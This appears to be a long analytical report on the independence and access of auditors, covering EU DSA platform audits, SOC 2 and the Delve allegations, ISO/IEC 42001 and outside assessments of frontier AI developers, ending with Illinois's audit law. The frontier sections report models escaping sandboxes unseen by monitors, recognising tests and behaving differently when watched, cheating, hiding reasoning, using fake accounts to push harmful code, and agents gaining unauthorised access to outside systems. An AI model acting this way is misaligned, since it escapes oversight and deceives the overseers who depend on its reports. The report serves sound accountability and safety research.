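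Each platform chooses its own auditor, so the auditor has the usual reasons to be lenient towards a paying client. European Commission rules require the platform to verify the auditor's capabilities and independence, according to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*. Britain's online safety law gives the regulator more control, because Ofcom can either nominate a "skilled person" to investigate or approve one the provider suggests, according to *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024).

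Three of the Big Four accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. The table combines counts from Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* with percentages from KPMG (2026).

| | First round, 2024 | Second round, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms with published reports | 19 | 21 |
| Platforms with negative findings | 18 | 19 |
| Positive opinions | 72% | 79% |
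| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative opinions | 11% | 6% |

The percentages must refer to individual obligations, because almost every platform received at least one negative finding. The improvement may be real, since platforms had a year to correct what the first audits found. But KPMG audits platforms itself, and its three percentages add up to 100% in both years, which leaves no share for obligations on which auditors gave no opinion.

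### When auditors decline to answer

In the first round of DSA audits, auditors declined to say whether AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok were assessing and reducing systemic risks properly. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook and KPMG gave none on six for TikTok. The auditors argued that the European Commission, which was investigating the platforms, might hold important evidence they hadn't seen.

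Holznagel sees no legal basis for this refusal, particularly since EY confirmed that Facebook had cooperated fully. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement*, suspects that the auditors feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. Declining to answer is more honest than guessing, and it warns readers that the question is still open. But it deprives the Commission of a second view where it already suspects a breach.

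Where auditors did reach conclusions, they often let the platform define the standard. EY's contract with Meta ruled out legal interpretation, so the audit criteria repeated the wording of the law alongside Meta's definitions of vague terms. For example, Meta defined a "timely" response to a user's complaint as one within 72 hours, and EY could check whether Facebook met that deadline without asking whether 72 hours was quick enough. Readers who expect the audit to show whether Facebook obeys the DSA learn only whether it follows Meta's interpretation of the law.

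The auditors were most cautious about algorithms. EY inspected documents and code for YouTube's recommender system, which chooses videos for users, but stated that it gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements in other reports. The DSA entitles auditors to all relevant data, access that New York's auditors lacked, but the DSA auditors mostly used it to check whether the platform had followed a procedure and documented it.

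The auditors have a partial defence, because nobody has settled how much risk to "civic discourse" is too much, and an auditor who picks a threshold may be wrong. But this doesn't excuse them from simpler checks. Holznagel found little sign that auditors had tested how platforms handle complaints by sending in large numbers of test complaints. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, examined the same 19 audits and found significant problems with how auditors verified the platforms' transparency practices.

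Hiring specialist subcontractors might not be enough. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* questions whether a subcontractor's negative opinion would always appear in the main auditor's report. The subcontractor depends on the main auditor, which depends on the platform for its next contract.

### X replaces a critical auditor

X, formerly Twitter, hired the consultancy FTI for its first audit. FTI gave opinions on matters under investigation and was the only auditor in that round to give negative opinions on systemic risk. It found that X hadn't properly assessed how its recommender system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X said it had assessed data-related risks separately, but it never produced that assessment. X also had a policy of leaving some borderline posts up while limiting their reach. FTI criticised X for treating this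 policy purely as a safety measure, when it could also create risks.

X refused to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the Commission might reach a different view. For the second round it hired BDO, which gave no conclusion on the obligations under investigation. The switch doesn't prove that X was punishing FTI, since the DSA allows platforms to change auditors, some other audit regimes require it, and AliExpress changed auditors too. But BDO belongs to an industry group that had advised auditors to hold back during investigations, so X could expect it to say less.

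On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency obligations. Such decisions can sometimes confirm or contradict an auditor, but the fine is little evidence of whether FTI's negative opinions on systemic risk were right. Those opinions concerned different obligations, which the Commission was still investigating when Albert wrote. BDO had given no opinion for the Commission to contradict.

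The same difficulty arises with TikTok. In November 2026 the European Commission (2026) announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached the DSA. TikTok's first audit contains no conclusion on protecting children or on systemic risk, so it can't be compared with any Commission decision on those subjects. In *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, written for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, Sarah K (2026) writes that the Commission has been testing platforms' own risk assessments, including on children's safety and addictive design. The first auditors mostly avoided this work.

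The audits will soon matter directly for AI. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). OpenAI will therefore have to hire a DSA auditor, who will need to decide what to say about a chatbot's algorithm. The latest platform reports have just started to appear, and Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call them lengthy and often hard to understand.

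### Who stands behind a SOC 2 report

Most AI companies meet auditors much earlier, when a large customer asks for a SOC 2 report, which is an accounting firm's opinion on a company's controls for protecting data, such as whether it removes a departing employee's access. A Type 1 report covers how the controls are designed on a particular date, while a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period of months.

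Suppose a bank wants to buy an AI assistant from a start-up. The start-up describes its controls and collects evidence that they work, often with compliance software that connects to its systems and gathers records automatically. An independent accounting firm tests the evidence and signs a report. The bank relies on the report, although it didn't choose the auditor and usually doesn't see the underlying evidence. The start-up pays both the software vendor and the auditor.

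Some vendors now combine compliance preparation and auditing. Thoropass sells compliance software and has its own accounting firm, which assigns an auditor on the first day, according to YesPress' promotional profile, *Thoropass*. Early contact can keep a company from spending months on evidence that the auditor will reject. But the same business is paid both to help the client prepare and to judge the result.

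Even an excellent SOC 2 report has a limited scope. A start-up may guard a bank's data carefully while its assistant gives customers dangerous financial advice. *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* complains that companies have turned the report into a checkbox exercise. This happens easily when the buyer only needs to record that a report exists.

### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026 an anonymous writer called DeepDelver accused Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software, of helping to produce reports with little or no basis. DeepDelver claims to have worked for a former Delve client and to have investigated with other customers. The post, *Delve*, describes customers adopting and signing ready-made documents while doing hardly any work themselves.

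According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the main allegations are that Delve fabricated evidence and sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper testing. *The Delve Scandal*, a blog post by another compliance company, Captain Compliance, also accuses Delve of generating the auditors' conclusions in advance. If that is true, the auditors were signing conclusions written before they had investigated.

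Delve denies wrongdoing. It called the post "misleading" and said the post contained inaccurate claims, The American Bazaar reports. Delve attributes the similarities between reports to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Several AI companies, including Lovable and Wispr Flow, still announced that they were moving to other vendors.

The template explanation is plausible. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, which treats the allegations as established, says that 493 of 494 reports were nearly identical and shared a typo. The typo shows that someone copied text, as people do when they use a template, but not whether an auditor tested each client's controls. The auditors' working papers would be much better evidence, because they should show when each test took place, what the auditor looked at and when someone wrote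 the conclusion. A Type 2 conclusion written before the end of the period it covers would be very hard to explain.

Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, cut ties with the company, and WeMoral also reports a class action. Neither proves that the reports were false, because an investor can leave to protect its reputation and a lawsuit begins with unproven allegations. The accounting profession could help settle the matter by examining the audit firms' files, at least for firms licensed in the United States.

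Compliance vendors' customers carry much of the risk. IANS warns that companies that relied on flawed reports may face liability themselves. A start-up that bought a report in good faith may have promised its own customers a level of security that nobody checked, and proof that it paid for the report doesn't fix that.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

AI companies can also pay to be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It requires the organisation to set policies, assign responsibilities, assess risks and the effects of its systems on people, and review how well all this works. A certifier checks whether this management system meets the standard within a stated scope, which may cover only part of the company.

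The certificate doesn't attest that any particular model is safe. A hiring-software vendor could have a sound procedure for measuring bias, find an impact ratio of 0.6 for women, record the risk and assign someone to reduce it. Its management system could be working as intended while the tool still disadvantages women. Michael Power's concern about auditing controls instead of the activity applies here.

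The certificate still has some value, because a company that records who approved a model and why will be easier to question when something goes wrong. But a buyer should read the stated scope and ask separately for test results on the model it plans to use. These checks matter more when compliance software lets companies reuse evidence across standards. Thoropass lets clients use the same evidence for more than 30, including ISO/IEC 42001. It makes sense to reuse a list of who can enter the server room, but the list won't help anyone judge a model's answers.

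### Different remedies for different failures

A second measurement is the best remedy for false audit results. A checker who asked for applicants' records would have caught the client that assumed half its applicants were women, and a second auditor could retest a sample of SOC 2 controls without warning. But if a New York employer has published an accurate impact ratio, a second auditor will get the same number, and the tool may still reject older applicants or favour men at the cutoff the employer actually uses. Lawmakers have to change what the audit measures, for example by adding age or requiring the ratio at that cutoff.

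Gerchick and colleagues also recommend a public collection of all the audits in a standard format. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so applicants and researchers could no longer compare the two. A collection would stop this, though it wouldn't reveal employers that had wrongly exempted themselves. To find them, the city would have to require every large employer to declare whether it uses a hiring tool and, if it claims an exemption, explain why.

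Auditors who answer broad questions without enough evidence need either more access or permission to say less. New York could require vendors to give auditors the data. The DSA already grants access, so the Commission would have to specify what auditors must test. If an auditor declines to give an opinion on a provision, the Commission could also appoint a different auditor for that provision at the platform's expense. Under that rule, X could still have replaced FTI with BDO, but it would not have chosen the auditor for the obligations under investigation.

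## How much do outside assessors of frontier AI developers see?

Assessors of frontier AI developers have mostly had to ask for data, whereas auditors of the largest online platforms have a legal right to the data they need. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. When a developer opens its records, it usually negotiates a contract whose terms outsiders rarely see, and it can influence the assessment's timing and scope and what the assessor publishes. New audit laws change this for some developers, as the next section explains, but the best-known assessments of 2026 took place on terms the developers had agreed to.

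How much an assessor needs to see depends on the claim. Anyone with an account can test a developer's claim that its new model refuses to help anyone make a biological weapon. To test a claim that the model couldn't help much even if it tried, an assessor needs a version that doesn't refuse. To check a claim that the copies working inside the company aren't sabotaging its research, an assessor needs to see work that no customer sees.

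### From a customer account to the developer's offices

| What the assessor gets | What it can test | What it still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface: the product customers use | Whether the product refuses dangerous requests | What the model could do if the refusals failed |
| The model without safeguards | How dangerous its abilities are | Whether the model was doing its best |
| Internal reasoning and weights: the notes a model writes while it works, and the numbers it learned in training | Whether it cheated or failed on purpose | Any thinking it didn't write down, unless the weights reveal it |
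| Internal documents | Whether public safety claims match the developer's own evidence | Whether the documents are complete |
| Staff interviews | Whether staff follow the procedures and agree on what the results mean | What staff don't know or won't say |
| Internal deployment: the models and monitoring in use inside the company | Whether the developer controls models it hasn't released | Problems that leave no trace in the records |

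An assessor doesn't always climb these levels in order, and may read internal documents without ever running the model.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was able to run a test that customers could not, on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. It asked the model to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can do, while a monitoring program watched. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the model's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The figure leaves out the 64% of test runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

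Assessors can't see everything a model can do, even when they test it without safeguards. In June, METR (2026), a Californian non-profit that evaluates frontier models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but they weren't hard enough to find the limits of the model's abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, though for this judgment it had to rely partly on trends in earlier models and a little information from Anthropic.

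An assessor may be able to tell from a model's written reasoning whether it failed a dangerous task on purpose or was unable to do it, which the failure alone doesn't show. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 helped establish that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose, and found many cases of cheating. An assessor who also had the weights could retrain the model to see whether it had been holding back, or study its internal activity.

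Documents can show that a public statement sounds more certain than the evidence behind it. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a twofold speedup and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The public statement was defensible, but few readers would have guessed how close the estimate was to a doubling.

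In interviews with METR, Anthropic's staff agreed little on the reasons for this speed-up. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. An assessor who had only the polls, or only one of the interviews, could have reached a very different conclusion.

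Internal deployment matters because developers use new models before they release them, and never release some of them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without the company's knowledge or permission. According to a machine-generated summary, URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), METR analysed 44 incidents and concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but couldn't make it very robust. Assessors would have learned little about this risk from testing the public products.

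### Records the developer has to find first

An assessor who reads a developer's records usually depends on the developer to find them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour using data OpenAI supplied. Mint Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that the investigators reviewed 1.2 million cache entries and about 1,300 very long transcripts, and made some of their major findings only after OpenAI gave them more complete data. If they had relied on the first data they received, they could have published an honest report that missed those findings.

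A developer can also withhold records without meaning to. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company noticed them in August while gathering material for METR, and that they contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Preparing for an outside review had improved the company's own search. The episode also shows that an assessor should ask how the developer chose the records, and should be able to search for others.

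### The four AI Assurance Levels

An "independent assessment" can mean a few days testing a chatbot or months working inside a company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much a conclusion depends on trusting the developer. Higher levels generally cost more and take longer because the auditor checks more claims directly.

At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can assess mainly the properties of a particular system. In January 2026 the paper placed the best existing practice at this level and recommended it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. For the companies closest to the state of the art, it recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal. An AAL-2 auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's claims and looks at risks across the whole organisation. The audit could cover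 how well the company protects its models from theft and who decides whether a model is safe to use.

The auditor assumes even less at AAL-3 and AAL-4, but only an AAL-4 audit could rule out that the company had deceived the auditor about something important. The paper describes both levels as not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and calls for research and pilot audits to make them so.

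The levels would be useful even if nobody got beyond the second, because readers could see what an audit hadn't established. TÜV Rheinland's visits to the PIP implant factory would have ranked low on such a scale, but patients couldn't tell that from the certificate. A reader who saw "AAL-1" on a report about an AI model would at least know that the auditor hadn't ruled out deception.

Miles Brundage, the paper's corresponding author, works at AVERI, an institute with an obvious interest in the growth of frontier auditing. Other authors come from organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, as well as the testing company UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company. Many of them could gain work or influence from more auditing. But the paper also proposes rules that would restrict auditors, including compulsory disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people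 moving between auditors and developers, and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on America's PCAOB.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic argued that misalignment, meaning AI systems acting against their developer's intentions, posed little danger of catastrophe. METR reviewed this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They could check whether the argument was coherent but not whether the evidence was accurate.

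In the contents list of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment running through a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards such as monitoring would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. Someone who doubts one of these claims can still accept the report's conclusion based on the others.

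Jurkovic and colleagues did roughly that. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

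This agreement is much less reassuring than it first appears, because a model's limited abilities protect the public only until somebody trains a more capable one, and Anthropic was doing that while METR wrote. If the next model is capable enough to do serious damage, the case for its safety will have to depend on the alignment training and safeguards that METR found less convincing.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led METR's reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version, who could not see those examples, would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

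In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on an earlier Anthropic report. It agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but found that the report didn't adequately support this. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of how its staff used the model, and had counted a missing answer as a "no" in its summary. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. In October, METR reviewed only the report, so it had much less to add.

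### Evidence that only the assessor sees

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team deeper, "employee-like access". Six METR staff received company computers, a workspace and permissions close to those of Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), but it can require METR to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This arrangement looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, at least on access.

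METR's November study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR saw internal training data and test scores for unreleased models, and talked to the researchers who could explain them. It neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

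METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on what was missing. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. These disclosures protect readers, because a company that could cut passages silently could make a weakly supported conclusion look complete. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in mid-July, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold, a view Anthropic allowed it to publish.

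But outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning where the evidence is missing. Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied a week later that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

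The parliamentary committee is a forum in Bovens's sense, but it could question only the conclusions, not the evidence. METR probably knows the answers to many of the committee's questions about Anthropic, but its agreement with the company presumably prevents it from sharing them. Deep access has made the assessor much better informed, but not the people who are supposed to oversee the developer.

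Ajeya Cotra, a writer on AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the study of whether humans could lose control of AI is too young to have settled methods, so talk of "verifying" and "auditing" may be premature. Researchers can't debate evidence they can't see or use it to work out better standards. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the public would get a summary or redacted report, while the company's board, executives and in some cases regulators would get the full one. That would have helped Byrne's committee if it counted as a regulator, but it would not help other researchers.

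### Models that suspect a test

An assessor with every record can still misjudge a model that behaves differently during tests. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. A model that detects a test could behave better during it, like a Gujarat factory expecting its auditor, even if no one at the company arranged this.

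凤凰网 reports that AISI also found that models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether someone is monitoring them, so an assessor can't assume that good behaviour in a test will continue outside it. The 96% alone doesn't mean that the model misbehaves whenever it thinks nobody is testing it, because a model could suspect a test and still behave just as well outside one.

During one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to push a real programmer to accept harmful code. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the newer models knew they were being evaluated. More tests of the same kind can't settle the question, since the newer models might recognise those too. Records of a model's ordinary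 work inside the company would be better evidence, because the model has less reason to suspect a test there. This is a strong argument for giving assessors access to internal deployment.

A model's written reasoning may become less useful to assessors as well. When AISI gave models mathematics problems and didn't let them write down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. A model that can solve harder problems this way can also do more reasoning that assessors never see. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when AISI told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models leave content out without being told to.

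AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems might become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than expected. Assessors may therefore need more access each year to reach the same confidence.

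### Reports that age and assessors in short supply

METR published its review of the misalignment argument on 20 October, about three months after the July date its conclusion applied to. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust their models and the software around them. They want each report to list its assumptions and to expire automatically when one of them stops being true. For example, a finding that a model is safe to use because it has no internet access would expire when the developer connected it.

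Some parts of a company change more slowly than its models. An assessor might review how the company makes safety decisions once a year, return for each major release or serious incident, and run automated tests on the public interface in between. METR (2026) also prefers periodic reviews of a whole company to judging a single model at launch. A launch review comes too late for a model that has already been working inside the company for months.

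Few organisations can do this work. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the pace of development and the rising cost of computing power are straining outside evaluators while models become harder to measure. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. An assessor with thousands of internal files can learn little more than an ordinary customer if none of its staff can interpret a training run.

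AI can help assessors read records, but its analysis needs checking. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in analysed the records with agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Mint Research, these agents repeatedly left out evidence, made mistakes and expressed too much confidence. The investigators were also using an OpenAI model to examine the behaviour of OpenAI's own agents. There was no sign that this biased the results, but an assessor would do better to repeat such an analysis with another company's model and personally read a sample of the transcripts.

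### Why developers limit access, and how to make it safer

Developers limit access for three main reasons. Attackers might steal models or data from an assessor, competitors might learn trade secrets, and a published finding might help someone misuse a model. Anthropic says some of its safety information is useful to malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training.

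The security concern is reasonable. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026, and that in May attackers probed its systems and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes no sensitive information leaked. Still, a non-profit that holds the secrets of four leading developers is an attractive target, and it probably can't spend as much on security as they can.

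Assessors can also cause harm when they run models without safeguards. AISI gave its agents internet access for a cybersecurity test, and in a small number of runs the agents acted against real people and systems. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work only after it had tightened internet access and begun monitoring tests as they ran, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. The four incidents that Anthropic found in its transcripts also happened in tests that an outside partner had built, where a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet.

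Some of these risks shrink if assessors go to the data instead of having it sent to them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that part of an audit team could go to the company's premises to see the most sensitive material, under a strict confidentiality agreement. METR's team at Anthropic, working on company computers, is close to this model. But a company that owns the computers could see which files the assessors open and might work out what they suspect. The agreement could forbid the company to monitor this, and an outside technician could check the access logs.

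Another proposal is to let an AI system summarise or analyse information that is too sensitive to share directly. This would protect trade secrets well, but the summary might leave out what the assessor needed, as GPT-5.6 Sol's analyses did in the OpenAI investigation. An assessor should at least be able to compare a random sample of the summaries with the originals before relying on the rest.

Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason to withhold evidence from public authorities than from competitors. White wrote that the redacted information could speed up other AI developers. That explains why Anthropic wouldn't publish it, but a committee or regulator could read it in confidence. Companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers under similar terms. Each additional reader makes a leak more likely, but a few officials in a secure room would add little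 to the risk Anthropic already takes with its own staff.

### Who pays and who can end the arrangement

The table compares METR's recent work with developers. The terms have changed within a few months.

| Assessment | What METR saw | What the developer controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Internal agents at four companies, February–March 2026 | Information about agents in use inside the companies | Each company could redact claims, or leave the pilot without anyone announcing it |
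| Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September | Ten working days with the model and its reasoning, 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and one interview | Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version |
| Misalignment review, October | The internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
| Research speed, published in November | Test scores for unreleased models, training data and interviews | Anthropic could decline requests and redact non-public information |
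| Team inside Anthropic, from October | Internal tools and systems, much as Anthropic's own risk team does | Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto the risk analysis |

Payment by the company being assessed is less of a problem here than it was in Gujarat. METR (2026) says it assessed Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, so it had no fee to lose by criticising Anthropic. AISI is part of a British government department, so developers don't control its budget. Anthropic also expects its evaluators to hold no equity in the company.

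An unpaid assessor can still have something to lose. METR's influence depends on seeing what others can't, and a developer that dislikes a report can offer less access next time. Future access would replace future fees in the inequality that explains why auditors go easy on clients. Judging by its reviews, METR doesn't seem afraid of this. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and again in October, when Anthropic could have vetoed the review. But we can judge only the reviews that Anthropic let METR publish, and a vetoed review might never have become public.

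*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too little independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Rules for financial auditors would probably prohibit some of these relationships, but in a field this small, a rule against all social ties would exclude many of the people with the skills to do the work.

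Gyges's strongest point is that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to embed outside evaluators, he compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. A bank can't ask its supervisor to leave, whereas Anthropic could break its public commitment, though that would damage its reputation. If the six people in Anthropic's offices discovered that a model was dangerous, they could tell the company and, subject to redactions, the public, but they couldn't order anyone to switch it off.

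## Do the new frontier audit rules make auditors answerable?

The METR team inside Anthropic depends on a promise that the company could withdraw. From January 2028, an Illinois law will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Under a law passed in September 2026, California will designate competent auditors, but developers won't have to use them. Six companies have promised the White House that they will each hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and the EU asks for outside tests of the most powerful models through a voluntary code. Most of these rules cover the developer's duties in more detail than the consequences for an auditor who does a bad job.

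### What an Illinois auditor has to examine

On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). California and New York already required large developers to publish safety information. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says the Illinois law goes significantly further by adding the annual audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as independent verification, rather than reliance only on developers' own documents.

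The audit is compulsory for a "large frontier developer", a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The operations count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A capable model trained with less computing power falls outside the Act. A start-up with a huge model and little revenue has to publish some basic information but doesn't need an auditor.

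The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and its audit requirement a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). A company that first qualifies after that has 90 days to comply. The developer must "retain" an auditor each year, but the Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until well into 2028 or later.

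Under the enrolled text, which is the version the legislature sent to the governor, the auditor checks only the developer's compliance with Section 10. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, and make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Lawyers describe the subject of the audit less precisely. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) refers to audits "of AI models", while Levi and colleagues refer to audits of developers' compliance, which is closer to the enrolled text but still a little too broad.

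Other sections require the developer to report serious incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers, and the audit doesn't cover these duties directly. An auditor might still find a concealed incident, because the framework has to describe how the developer identifies and responds to serious incidents, and the developer has to follow it.

Under Section 10, the developer largely sets its own standard. Its framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, such as which abilities would make a model dangerous and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The Act doesn't specify what level of danger is too high. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to delay any model that completes a simulated attack on a bank's network in more than half of its attempts. Its new model succeeds in 40% of attempts, and the developer releases it. The auditor can check that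 the tests took place, that 40% is the right figure and that the people who approved the release saw it. If all three are true, the developer has complied, even if most security experts would consider 40% alarming. Facebook's auditor was in a similar position when it checked whether Meta answered complaints within a deadline Meta had chosen.

The Act also gives developers a reason to promise less. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined, so its lawyers will prefer "we consider delaying the model" to "we delay the model". A developer that weakens its framework must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. This should discourage the most obvious weakening, but nothing comparable discourages vague wording in the first version.

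This narrow question still has an advantage, because whether a developer ran a test it had promised is a matter of fact. A back-check could therefore expose a false answer much more easily than it could expose a false opinion on whether a model is safe.

### What the auditor sees and what the state gets

The developer must give the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. An Illinois auditor would therefore have a legal right to see the kind of examples that Anthropic left out of its public risk report. METR's reviewers saw those examples without such a right, and became more pessimistic as a result.

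It is less clear whether the auditor can run a model or interview staff, because "materials" most naturally means documents and data. An auditor could argue that it has to talk to the people who operate the internal controls to write the "detailed assessment" of them that the Act requires. But the Act doesn't name anyone to settle disagreements about what is reasonably necessary, so the auditor's best response to a refusal is to record it. The report must describe the audit's methods and the nature of the information reviewed, so a reader may notice if the auditor saw only policies. Pressing for access would probably get an auditor to the second AI Assurance Level rather than the first.

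To protect trade secrets and security, the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises without copying documents or taking notes. These precautions against theft are sensible, but they make the auditor harder to check because it has no working papers to show an inspector. Keeping the auditor's notes in a locked archive at the developer's office would solve this, provided the developer couldn't alter them.

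The auditor's report has to cover:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for better compliance;
- the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the authority to carry them out;
- the audit team's names, its conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages them.

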